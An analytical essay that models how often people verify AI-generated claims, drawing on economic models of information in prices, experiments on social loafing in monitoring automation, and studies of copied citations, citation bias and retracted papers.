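The draft is marked "Preliminary and Incomplete", and its results that allow for learning from prices are numerical and cover three groups of traders. A fully revealing price also remains a possible solution, but Breugem sets it aside because a market approaches the other solution as its noise shrinks to zero. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since for one level of risk aversion the draft gives the unexplained share of the evidence as 7.9% in one place and 2.5% in another. If the argument holds, it gives a different reason why some information stays hidden, so the price still isn't fully reliable.

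Vives proposes a way for prices to aggregate information efficiently while traders still pay for it. His traders value the asset partly for reasons of their own, as banks do when they bid for a central bank's money. A bank learns about both the market and its own needs from the same research, so it gains from research even if the price perfectly reflects the part of the value that all the banks share. If the traders' valuations are too closely correlated, the private benefit is too small and the paradox returns.

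Checking an AI answer can also have private benefits. A doctor may open the study behind an AI-written summary to see whether the study's patients resemble hers. She would do this even if she fully trusted the summary, and she might find an error in it along the way. A reader who only wants to know whether the summary is correct has no reason to open the study if he already trusts the summary.

### From prices to AI answers

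In the AI case, the shared answer corresponds to the price, and users who check it correspond to informed traders. Noise corresponds to whatever stops users from learning about each other's checks.

The central result also applies to checking AI claims. Under the private rule, no user of the $2 claim would check it if other people's checks had already brought the chance of an error below 1%. Self-interested checking therefore cannot keep the error rate far below c/L, which is 1% here. The volunteer's dilemma gives the same figure for a large group, because 5% of claims are false and 20% of those go unchecked.

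The AI system's original error rate doesn't affect this result, just as the amount of information to be found didn't affect the uninformed trader's risk. If the system were wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, a large group would check more, and if it were wrong 2% of the time, they would check less. In both cases, about 1% of the system's claims would still be false and unchecked. Until the error rate falls below 1%, improving the system lets users check less but doesn't reduce the errors they see. This assumes that users know the error rate and behave as the equilibrium predicts. In experiments, large groups volunteered more than the equilibrium predicts.

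Noise works in a similar way up to a point. When fewer checks reach other users, users check more, and the detection rate stays the same. But removing the noise doesn't cause a breakdown, because a lone checker would still have a reason to keep checking.

The largest difference is in what a discovery is worth. A trader who learns that a $100 share is worth only $80 can borrow 1,000 of them, sell them, and make up to $20,000 buying them back later. The more people are willing to buy at the wrong price, the more she can make. A user who finds that the $2 claim is false saves $200, whether 100 people rely on it or a million. If she is one of 100 and says nothing, the others lose $19,800, and none of that would have come to her if she had warned them. (She could make money from the error if it affected the price of something she can trade, but most claims don't.)

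The evidence on index funds gives little reassurance about AI answers. If too many investors stop doing research, prices get worse and the remaining researchers earn more. With an AI answer, the total damage from an error grows as more people use it without checking, but the reward for finding the error doesn't.

Trading also passes information on automatically, because an informed trader has to buy or sell to profit, and this moves the price everyone sees. But a user who finds an error in an AI's answer can just stop relying on it, and the next person who asks may get the same answer. Her check helps others only if she reports the error and they see the report, or if the system's developer corrects the answer. A share also has one price at a time, while an AI system may word its answer differently for each user, so a correction to one version doesn't obviously apply to another.

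The numbers in the formula don't transfer to AI claims either. A ρ² of 0.97 measures how closely a price follows θ, not how many of an AI system's claims are true. The model also doesn't show whether a market does the right amount of research, a question that Grossman and Stiglitz explicitly left open. Markets can reward research that has little value to society. Chen and colleagues cite Hirshleifer's 1971 example of traders who profit by learning early what everyone would soon have learned anyway. With a shared answer, the usual problem is instead too little checking.

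Paying users for the errors they find would put them in a position more like traders', but it matters what the payment rewards. Chen and colleagues simulated markets in which a sponsor pays a monitor to supply evidence for settling contracts. Paying for each report filled the record with repeats and raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market. They recommend paying for the new information each piece of evidence adds, and counting agreement among copies of the same AI agent as a single source.

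## What happens when people merely assume that a claim has been checked?

In the mixed equilibrium, a large group exposes about 80% of false claims because every user correctly estimates how often the others check. Readers of an AI-written report rarely know how often others check. One reader may assume that the author opened the sources, and another that somebody must already have caught the mistakes of a product with millions of users. Believing without evidence that someone else has checked is *assumed verification*. It saves the reader $2, just as free-riding does, but the check he relies on may not have happened.

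### How sure a user has to be

Suppose a user comes across the $2 claim after other people have had time to check it, and he has heard nothing against it. Let r be the chance, in his opinion, that one of them made an effective check, meaning one that would have exposed the claim if it were false and whose result would have reached him. If the claim is true, he hears nothing in any case. If it is false, he hears nothing only when there was no effective check, which has probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the claim is false, given the silence:

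- P(false | silence) = p(1 − r)/(1 − pr)

Checking is worth $2 to him as long as the remaining risk that the claim is false is above c/L, or 1%. With p = 5%, that risk falls to 1% when r = 0.04/0.0495, so he stops checking once he thinks the chance of an earlier effective check is above about 81%. (The figure was 80% when everyone decided at the same time. A user who has waited and heard nothing can rule out the cases in which a check has already exposed the claim, so the remaining risk is slightly higher.) The threshold rises with the stakes, so a user who would lose $2,000 should keep checking until r reaches 98%. If only 2% of such claims were false, a user with $200 at stake would stop checking at 51%.

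If all 100 users are above the threshold, nobody checks and the detection rate is zero. A user who puts r at 82% behaves the same as one who puts it at 99%, so mild overconfidence can lower the detection rate as much as complete certainty.

Wrongly assuming that a claim has been checked also does damage when only some users do it. Suppose 50 of the 100 users assume that somebody has checked, and the other 50 don't know this and keep checking with the 1.6% probability that would be right if all 100 did the same. The chance that nobody checks rises from 20% to 44%. If the second group knew about the first, each of its members would check about 3.2% of the time, and the detection rate would return to about 80%.

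### "If it were false, I would have heard"

People often assume that a claim has been checked because nobody has complained about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has analysed a related kind of reasoning, in which a person rejects a report because she would have heard about it by now if it were true. Here, people accept a claim because they think somebody would have objected if it were false. That can be a good argument. If a newspaper printed the wrong date for a national election, readers would point out the mistake within hours, so someone who sees no correction a week later can trust the date without looking it up.

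The strength of the argument depends almost entirely on how often the earlier users checked. Suppose 100 people have already used the $2 claim, none has complained, and any complaint would have reached the next user.

| Chance that each earlier user checked | Chance that none of the 100 checked | Chance of error after the silence | Average loss from trusting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% | $0.06 |
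| 1.6% | 20% | 1.0% | $2.08 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 3.1% | $6.18 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4.5% | $9.09 |
| 0% | 100% | 5% | $10.00 |

If other users check at a rate of 5%, their silence is better evidence than most checks would be, but at 0.1% it is worth almost nothing, and the user should still spend the $2 on her own check. The dividing line is about 1.6%, the same rate as in the equilibrium for 100 users, because in both cases the user is deciding whether about a hundred other people have made her own check unnecessary.

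The chance of error depends on the rate of effective checks, meaning those that catch the error and warn the next user. If 5% of users check but only one in ten of them would report an error where the next user could see it, the relevant row is 0.5%, and the chance of error is 3.1% instead of 0.03%. The effective rate also falls if most checkers look only at whether a cited paper exists, when the error is in what the claim says the paper found. Time matters too, since a claim published this morning may have had three users instead of 100.

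A user who doesn't know the checking rate can't use the average of the possible rates to estimate the chance of error. Suppose she thinks 5% and 0.1% are equally likely. Their average, 2.55%, would put the chance of error at 0.4%, well below the 1% below which she need not check. But false claims that get past 100 users do so almost entirely when the rate is 0.1%, so the correct figure is 2.3% and she should check.

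She also can't find out from this one claim which of the two rates is right. Most claims are true, and nobody complains about a true claim however carefully people check it. She would hear nothing 95.0% of the time if the checking rate were 5%, and 99.5% of the time if it were 0.1%. If she hears nothing, she should raise her estimate of the probability that she is in the careless group from 50% to 51%.

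Silence is more informative over many claims, but it suggests that hardly anyone is checking. Suppose she has used 100 claims from the same source, each with 100 earlier users, and has never heard a complaint about any of them. If those users had checked at the 5% rate, she should have heard about five complaints, and the chance of hearing none is 0.6%. At the 0.1% rate, that chance is 62%. She should now be about 99% sure that hardly anyone checks. The other explanation is that the source makes far fewer errors than she thought. For the same reason, a newspaper that prints corrections gives its readers better grounds for trusting an uncorrected article than one that has never printed any.

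Users learn slowly from experience whether they were right to assume that claims had been checked. If 5% of claims are false, about 60% of users will see no false claims among their first ten. A user who loses $200 on a false claim learns something about her assumption only if she traces the loss back to the claim.

### Answers with a single reader

All of this applies only if other people have read the claim. When a chatbot writes an answer for one person, that person may be the only one who has seen it. If so, nobody else can have checked it, so r is zero, the silence is no evidence that the answer is right, and the chance of error is still 5%. A user who assumes that others have checked it ends up $8 worse off on average than if she had checked it herself.

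It is easy to assume that an answer has been checked when the product has so many users, even though only one of them received that answer. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 5% of them check an answer. Those 50,000 checks provide a lot of evidence about how often the chatbot is wrong. They show that about one answer in 20 is false, but they were checks of other answers, so they can't show whether this one is. The product's popularity might still give her some reason to think that it is more accurate than she had supposed, but p would have to fall below 1% before she could reasonably stop checking.

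Many people ask chatbots the same questions, so a user sometimes gets an answer that others have also received. If thousands of people have asked for the boiling point of acetone and received the same number, the next user can benefit from their checks, as long as somebody reported any error and the developer corrected it. To rely on those checks, she would have to be at least 81% sure that others had received the same claim, even if every claim that others receive were certain to be checked effectively. That much confidence may be reasonable for the boiling point of acetone, but not for a summary of her own contract or a list of references on a narrow question, where the wording of her request may have produced a combination of claims that nobody has seen before.

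Even when two users receive the same false claim from a chatbot, the second usually can't tell whether the first found the error. Their conversations are private, so the first user has nowhere to leave a correction for the second to see, as they sometimes could in the comments on a web page.

### Does company make people less careful?

*Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking* (Jun, Meng and Johar, 2017) provides the best-known experimental evidence on whether people check less because they believe others have checked. It reports eight online experiments on how people treat doubtful claims when others seem to be present. Each had between 175 and 385 participants, according to HealthDay (2017).

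In the first, 175 people logged on to a simulated news site and read 36 headlines, some of them false. One headline, according to Columbia Business School's press release, announced that scientists had declared the Great Barrier Reef dead. Participants marked each headline as true or false, or flagged it for fact-checking, and earned small sums for correct answers. Half of them saw only their own username at the side of the screen. The others also saw the names of 102 people who were supposedly logged on, and they flagged fewer headlines. Across the simulated news sites, people in company flagged about 35% fewer headlines than people alone. Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News* quotes the researchers as saying that participants greatly underestimated how much the presence of others would sway them.

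In another experiment, half of the 371 participants saw the same headlines laid out as Facebook posts. They flagged as few headlines as people in the company of others did, whether or not other names appeared on the screen.

In one version of the experiment, participants flagged 18% of the headlines when they expected the group to see their flags, compared with 11% among those who believed their flags were anonymous, according to a Columbia Business School article on the research. HealthDay reports that participants who expected others to see their judgements flagged as often as those who thought they were alone, so the rate for people alone must have been close to 18%. A fall from 18% to 11% is about the same size as the 35% average.

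Jun and colleagues considered three explanations: people might free-ride, follow a social norm of taking others at their word, or feel safer in a crowd and lower their guard. The researchers favour the last. They told participants in one experiment that they would work and earn their rewards independently, and in another that the other people logged on were not reading the same headlines. Flagging still fell in company. A free-rider would have no reason to flag less when the others are reading something else. An exercise that first made people more watchful also nearly doubled flagging in company, although it didn't change what anyone else was doing.

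This is fairly strong evidence against deliberate free-riding in these experiments, but weaker evidence against habitual free-riding. People who are used to leaving corrections to others online might go on doing so even in an experiment whose instructions make it pointless, and Johar herself suggested to HealthDay that a sense that others would take responsibility might play some part. Pacific Standard's own interpretation is that people assume somebody has probably verified a widely read story. That would be assumed verification, and it fits the Facebook result quite well. But it would not easily explain the experiment in which the other people were reading different material, since they could hardly have verified headlines they had not seen.

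Participants in the experiments flagged a headline by pressing a button to say that the claim needed verifying. They did not open a source or read anything further, so a free-rider would save very little effort by not flagging. The experiments therefore measure whether people notice that a claim is doubtful, which has to happen before they can consider leaving the check to someone else.

Other evidence suggests that money has a limited effect on this first step. *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* reports an experiment in which people could find out whether a news item was true. Its follow-up raised the bonus for each correct answer fivefold, to $1, and found no significant increase in checking. A user weighing c against pL should have checked more. But c was low in that study, and a dollar is still a small stake.

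If the 35% drop carried over to real checks, its effect would depend on how much people checked to begin with. If 100 users would each check with probability 5% on their own, a 35% cut would lower that probability to 3.25% and raise the chance that nobody checks from 0.6% to about 4%. If they started at 1%, the same cut would raise the chance that nobody checks from 37% to 52%. Free-riders would partly make up for the drop by checking more, but people who have become less vigilant would not.

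### Two people watching one machine

Participants in the headline experiments could not really share the work. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have studied a situation where people could, in which either one person or two supervised an automated system. They call the drop in effort *social loafing*, psychology's general term for working less hard in a group than alone.

In the earliest of these experiments (Domeinski and colleagues, 2007), people who believed that a crewmate was watching the same system made fewer checks and were more likely to miss failures than people who believed they were alone. But Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that those working alone checked so much that a pair could hardly do better. The experiment could therefore show that individuals checked less, but not whether having a second person helped.

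Cymek and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people operated a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants did arithmetic to order chemicals, exchanged coolant, and supervised a system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings, which took time away from the other tasks. As in the volunteer's dilemma, participants with a partner learned that if either of them caught an error, it would count for both. Partners could not see each other's screens.

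People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. People with a partner checked 85 each, and the gap widened as the session went on. Between them, the two members of a pair covered 125 diagnoses, 13 more than a person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. If two people had each checked at the solo rate and picked their diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137. So in this sample, loafing eliminated roughly half of the gain that a second person could have added.

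When a pair does no better than one person, neither member is necessarily mistaken about the facts. For the $2 claim, a lone user always checks, but two users in the mixed equilibrium together miss 4% of false claims. Participants in Berlin knew that they had a partner and that one check was enough, so they may have put their effort where it made more difference.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) supports this view. In two experiments, people with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people alone, and the pairs again did no better than individuals. Another group, who had partners but expected feedback on their individual performance, checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already found that announcing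 individual feedback reduced the loafing. The feedback gave people a personal reason to check but no new information about their partner, so a mistaken belief about the partner's diligence can't be the main cause. A general loss of vigilance could still be, because people who expect an assessment may also pay more attention.

An older experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals. It found no difference in how often they missed problems that an automated aid had overlooked, or in how often they followed the aid's advice when it was wrong. The experiment did not record how much each person checked, so there could be more than one explanation. People in crews may have checked less because they had a partner, cancelling out the benefit of a second person, or both members of a crew may have tended to miss the same things.

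Adding more people could make matters worse. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which crews of two or three outperform a single operator despite loafing, but larger crews are less reliable than one person. The same pattern appears if a lone operator catches 90% of failures and each additional person lowers everybody's rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three people then catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch only 83%. Real crews may not loaf this much, and the larger groups in the volunteering experiments did better than small ones.

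### When somebody really has checked first

A partner who works at the same time may or may not have checked, but when people work in sequence, the second often knows that the first has. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less and less over time, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

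In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) replaced the first inspector with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and participants had to move a small window over them to see any part clearly, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which an industrial robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. In fact, the robot inspected nothing, and the experimenters had placed the marks. Every defect in the first 240 pictures was marked, but five in the last 80 were not.

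Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups uncovered nearly the same share of each picture and reported the same effort and sense of responsibility. They also spent the same time on it, so an audit of hours worked would not have revealed the difference. Apparently the second group looked over about as much of each picture but took in less of what they saw.

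The result is only suggestive. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07, above the usual threshold of .05. The researchers had predicted a difference in this direction, but they had also predicted less searching, which they did not find. They used a physical robot because they expected people to treat it more like a colleague, so the effect may be smaller with software.

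The students' trust was not unreasonable either. Before the last block, the robot had marked 72 defects and missed none. A robot with a true miss rate of 4% would have such a run only about one time in 20. In the last block, its miss rate rose to 21% without warning. Even so, the robot and the student together found about 94 of the 96 defects, whereas a student alone found about 80%. The student's inattention led to about one more missed defect, far fewer than the number of extra defects found because of the robot's inspection.

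A "reviewed by an expert" label on an AI-written text puts the next reader in a similar position. Suppose readers can believe the label 90% of the time, and a reviewer who did the work catches 85% of false claims, about the same rate as the students working alone. Then r is 0.9 × 0.85, or 77%, just short of the 81% threshold. The remaining risk for a reader of the $2 claim is $2.44, so she should still check. If the reviewer had relied on an earlier automated check and caught only 66%, like the students behind the robot, the label would look the same, but r would be 59% and the remaining risk $4.18.

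## What do copied citations show about unchecked reuse?

Readers treat a citation much as they treat a "reviewed by an expert" label. They usually assume that the author opened the source, and they rarely open it themselves. Scholars' reference lists go back centuries, so they provide a long record of people reusing claims they could have checked. Researchers can still compare what an author wrote with what the source contains.

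An author who builds an experiment on a published result may lose months if it is wrong, but one who only needs a reference for a sentence in the introduction loses almost nothing, because few readers will look it up. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) quotes a passage from *Don Quixote* that advises a writer to copy a list of authors from another book, since "no one will trouble himself to verify whether you have followed them". For the writer of that introduction, opening the source is like the $50 check, which is worth its cost only to the group.

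### Identical misprints

Copying a reference usually leaves no trace, because a correct copy looks the same as a reference typed from the original, but a copied misprint can reveal it. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury used such misprints to estimate how many citers had gone to the original. They studied a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had received about 4,300 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page number or year, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Independent errors would rarely coincide like this, so most of the repeats must come from copying.

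Let T be the total number of misprinted citations, D the number of distinct misprints, and R the share of citers who took the reference from the original. At least T − D = 151 citers repeated somebody else's misprint. If the other 45 all used the original, then:

- R ≈ D/T = 45/196 = 23%

People who copy can also introduce a new misprint, so some of the 45 may not have used the original either. *Theory of citing* reaches the same figure without assuming that they did. On average, citers repeated each new misprint 151/45 = 3.4 times. They didn't know that it was a misprint, so they should have copied correct references just as often. Each reference taken from the original then leads to 3.4 copies, including copies of copies, and one reference in 4.4 comes from the original:

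- R = 1/(1 + 3.4) = 23%

Two refinements lower the estimate. The first accounts for copiers who make a fresh misprint, which hides their copying. If N is the number of citations, the estimate becomes R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D). The second accounts for the time misprints take to spread, which means that a given number of repeats implies more copying than the simple ratio suggests. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), Simkin and Roychowdhury applied all versions of the estimate to twelve well-known physics papers.

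| Method | Kosterlitz and Thouless | Range over the twelve papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct misprints divided by all misprints | 23% | 12–58% |
| Allowing for new misprints by copiers | 22% | 11–58% |
| Also allowing for the time misprints take to spread | 17% | 17–57% (no solution for one paper) |
| Simulation | 15% | 10–49% |

If R is the same for all twelve papers, its median estimate is 18%, and there is a 95% chance that it is below 34%. The researchers conclude from this that authors copied about 70–90% of citations from other reference lists. The estimate of R applies to citers who found the paper through somebody else's list. For little-cited papers, people who found the paper directly raise the share of citers who used the original. By the same model, about four of the ten people who cite a paper with ten citations used the original, and the average for the physics journal *Physical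 Review D* is about a third.

### Copied, but perhaps still read

The 2003 paper's abstract puts the result more strongly, estimating that "only about 20% of citers read the original". But a physicist who knows a famous paper well may still copy its page number from a reference list on her desk. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, typing a reference from the original took about as little effort as copying it from a list, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. Their reply is fair if the citer had the paper in front of her, but weak if she had read it in a library three years earlier. In 2005 they conceded that they could not rigorously prove that copiers had not read the paper, but they kept that assumption because it was the simplest.

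The method measures where references came from, so it misses copiers who also read the paper. If a quarter of the copiers had read it, 40% of all citers would have read it, and if half of them had, 60%. The method also errs in the other direction, because Simkin and Roychowdhury count anyone who took the details from a reliable database as a reader, even if that person never opened the paper.

Other objections matter less. Some authors repeat their own misprints, or those of a co-author, and correcting for this raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced some misprints. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 misprints, and 16 were correct in the original article. Some slips are also more likely than others, but a single slip would have to make up about 40% of all misprints to produce the same wrong page number 78 times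 by chance.

Copied content is better evidence that people hadn't read the source. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage by the philosopher Ortega, which the sociologists Cole and Cole had misquoted in three places. Seven later papers cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three mistakes. Anyone who had taken the words from Ortega's book would have got them right. Seven papers is a tiny sample, though, and an earlier study by Broadus found only 23% of 148 papers repeating a misquoted title from a well-known book. (References to papers that don't exist, which AI systems sometimes invent, are clearer still, since nobody can have read them.)

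Even 20% of citers opening the source should be plenty to catch errors. By comparison, only 1.6% of 100 users check the $2 claim in the mixed equilibrium. If 20% of citers compared the claim with the source and published what they found, an error would get past 20 citers about 1% of the time.

Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for the figure. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited 4,125 times in total. Some of those articles gave no source, and some changed the number or its context. It seems unlikely that even a fifth of their authors had looked for the evidence and noticed that there was none. Other authors may have looked, found nothing and left the figure out. Their work would not appear among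 the 76 articles, and unless they published what they found, later authors would learn nothing from their check.

### When the contrary evidence is already in print

A published check doesn't always reach the people who need it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages muscle. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements on the subject and found 242 that discussed β amyloid or the molecules it comes from. He recorded these statements and the 675 citations given for them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He also noted which papers reported relevant experimental data and which were reviews, animal or cell experiments,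 or something else. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with relevant experimental data.

Ten papers had primary data relevant to the belief. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

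The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. He then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. In that network, five of the six critical papers became authorities, as measured by the same kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages.

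Papers without data of their own did much of the rest, which he calls *amplification*. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. A reader who followed the supportive citations from paper to paper could take 220,553 different paths, and 95% of these ran through four review articles by one research group. (The number of paths exaggerates the strength of the belief. If 50 papers cite a review that cites four data papers, this adds 200 paths and no data.)

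Some statements also became firmer as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it to support the claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations given for this order of events, nine led to papers that didn't mention it. Greenberg groups such cases under *invention*. In a related distortion, three papers said a study had confirmed the belief, although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

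Greenberg also found citation bias or invention in eight of nine funded grant proposals obtained from the US National Institutes of Health.

He suggests that many authors may not have known about the critical data, since no review mentioned it. The belief would then be an *information cascade*, in which people adopt the prevailing view instead of relying on their own evidence. But ignorance can't explain everything, because the laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also published two of the critical ones, and its researchers can hardly have been unaware of their own results. They never cited the data in one of these two papers, although they cited other primary data papers on β amyloid 104 times.

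Greenberg didn't test whether the belief is true. He also studied only one belief, so the 94% doesn't measure how common such bias is. But the case shows that publishing a check may not be enough. Every user sees the refutation of the $2 claim, whereas these six critical papers either reached few of the people who repeated the belief or failed to persuade them. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that entrenched claims generally have this problem, because a bias towards affirmative citation works against attempts to criticise them.

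### The spinach story

People who set out to correct an error can also pass on claims they haven't checked. Rekdal (2014), in *Academic urban legends*, traces one example. Many people believe that spinach is unusually rich in iron, and many scientific authors have explained the belief by a misplaced decimal point that made the iron content look ten times too high. They often tell this story as a warning about careless science.

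Rekdal starts from a 1995 article by Larsson, which cites a humorous piece by Terence Hamblin in the 1981 Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*. Hamblin wrote that German chemists had discovered the misplaced decimal point in the 1930s but, as Rekdal points out, he gave no reference, names or other details that would help anyone confirm it. A reader who opened the piece could therefore see within minutes that it was no evidence for the story, but finding out what had really happened took far more work.

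In 2010, the criminologist Mike Sutton tried to trace the story that a misplaced decimal point made spinach famous. *Spinach in Blunderland* (Mielewczik and Moll, 2016) describes how he first concluded that Hamblin, who could no longer remember where he had read the story, had invented it. Sutton then found it in two texts from the 1970s by Arnold Bender and acknowledged that Hamblin had not originated it. Bender's version, quoted in *The Dysology Hypothesis* (2010), traces the high figure to analyses that a Dr von Wolff published in 1870, and the correction to a Professor Schupan in 1937. Bender wrote only that the fame of spinach "appears to have been based on" a misplaced decimal point, but Hamblin's version leaves out the "appears".

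Sutton could not find the decimal error in the older measurements. He attributed the high figures to poor methods, such as heating the samples in dishes that contaminated them with iron. He also found that the early Popeye comics, which usually feature in the story, recommended spinach for its vitamins.

Mielewczik and Moll think that Sutton's account is also incomplete, partly because he missed many German and French sources. They traced the first analysis of iron in spinach to an 1846 table, and the first description of spinach as rich in iron to an 1852 encyclopaedia entry, almost two decades before von Wolff's figures. A later investigation, *The wrong old narrative*, found a real decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article, but it concerned dried peas and beans. The investigator suspects that Bender combined this error in his memory with other oddities in spinach research.

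Most authors correctly concluded that spinach has no exceptional amount of iron. Someone who checked that conclusion against a modern food table would have found nothing wrong and might have taken the decimal point story on trust, even though confirming the first claim provides little evidence for the second.

### How often a source fails to support the claim

Traced cases like these are memorable, but nobody picked them at random. For a rate, researchers take a sample of published articles, open the sources and see whether they support what the articles say. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations. (A quotation here is any statement attributed to a source, word for word or not.)

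An estimated 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way. About half of these, or 8.0% of all quotations, are major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one example, authors made a statement about patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error is writing "42 patients" when the source reports 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes some quotations that cite a review instead of the study that produced the data, which many researchers count as an error even if the claim is accurate.

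Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, so the average is a rough guide to any particular journal. But results from other fields are close to the 8.0%. *MyCites* cites a study of 306 ecology citations, 7.2% of which did not support the claim at all. *Telephone Games* cites a psychology study in which 9.5% of 3,347 statements completely mischaracterised the earlier research.

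At an error rate of 8%, an article with 40 quotations contains about three that its sources don't support. A referee who opened five of the sources at random would find at least one unsupported quotation about a third of the time. The error rate shows no improvement across quotations published between 1984 and 2022, even though opening a source went from a trip to the library to a few clicks. Copying also became easier over that period, so this doesn't cleanly test whether people check more when checking is easier.

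The 8% does not measure p, the chance that a claim is false, because a claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't address it, or false even if it matches the source. Quotation errors also don't always mean that the author failed to open the source, since some authors read it and misunderstand it.

### Citing a paper after its retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes the result of a check that citing authors only have to look up, but many evidently don't. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that 462 of 515 retracted papers (90%) were cited after their retraction. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that this happened to 60% of the retracted papers that had any citations, and that 47% of all 5,693 citations to them came at least a year after the retraction.

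Not all of these citations reflect missed checks. An article may have been finished before the retraction and published after it, though a year's delay makes that less likely. Others may cite the paper as an example of misconduct. Some authors may have looked for a retraction and found none. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* lists unclear marking, hard-to-find notices and poor indexing among the reasons such citations continue.

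Retraction probably does reduce citations somewhat. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found that the median number of citations fell from four before retraction to one afterwards, excluding the first year. But most papers are cited less as they age, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to retraction. The study also found no significant difference in citations between papers with the word "retraction" in their titles and those without it. The word should deter authors who return to the journal's page before citing a paper. The result is consistent with authors working from saved copies or other people's reference lists, but with a median of one citation in both groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

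### Counting on others, hurried or careless?

The record shows that authors often reuse claims without checking them adequately, but it seldom shows why. Rekdal's abstract gives the usual explanation, that authors have used their sources lazily, sloppily or fraudulently. In an interview with Science Norway, he also blamed haste and the pressure to publish. In *Shades of grey in academic citation practice*, an article for the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, he describes a writer who finds a claim with a reference attached and assumes that the reference leads to the primary source. That writer may be relying on an earlier author to have read the source, which would be assumed verification. *Telephone Games* similarly concludes that most users of the inverse efficiency score, a psychological measure, relied on the judgement of earlier researchers. But both explanations are inferred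 from what people wrote, which would look the same if they had been in a hurry.

The misprint data allow a rough test of deliberate free-riding. In the volunteer's dilemma, someone in a group ten times as large checks about a tenth as often. The twelve physics papers had between 397 and 4,301 citations, so citers of the most popular ones should have gone to the original far less often. They apparently didn't. The simulated estimates average 23% for the three least-cited papers and 19% for the three most-cited, and Simkin and Roychowdhury found the data consistent with a rate of 20% for all twelve. This counts against citers who carefully adjust to the size of the audience. It doesn't count against those who vaguely assume that somebody must have read the paper, and with twelve papers and such uncertain estimates, a smaller effect could go unnoticed. (Anyone who repeats the test should avoid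 the simple ratio D/T, which falls as citations accumulate even if the share of readers stays the same.)

Newer methods can distinguish copying from misreading. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* looks for authors who learned of a paper through an intermediary but cite only the original. It compares the articles' wording and reference lists. An author whose wrong quotation closely follows one in an earlier article probably copied it, while an author who makes a new mistake may well have read the source and misunderstood it. Neither finding shows what the author believed about other people's checks.

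An experiment could test whether authors leave sources unchecked because they rely on other readers or because they lack time. A journal could ask everyone with an accepted article to recheck their references. It would tell a random half of them which of their sources other readers are known to have checked against the same claims, and give a random half of each group two extra weeks. It would then record which sources the authors open and how many quotations they correct.

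| Reason for not checking | Effect of learning that others have checked a source | Effect of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting on others | Authors open it less often | Little change |
| Hurry | Little change | Authors open more sources |
| Carelessness | Little change | Little change |

The journal would have to send every author the same initial request, because a reminder alone might make careless authors check. An author in a hurry might also use the information to decide which sources to skip, so the journal would have to test whether the effect persists among authors with extra time. To separate free-riding from assumed verification, it could ask authors beforehand how many earlier citers they think opened each source, then compare their guesses with a survey of those citers. Guesses that are far too high would point to assumed verification.

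## How often do people check what AI systems tell them?

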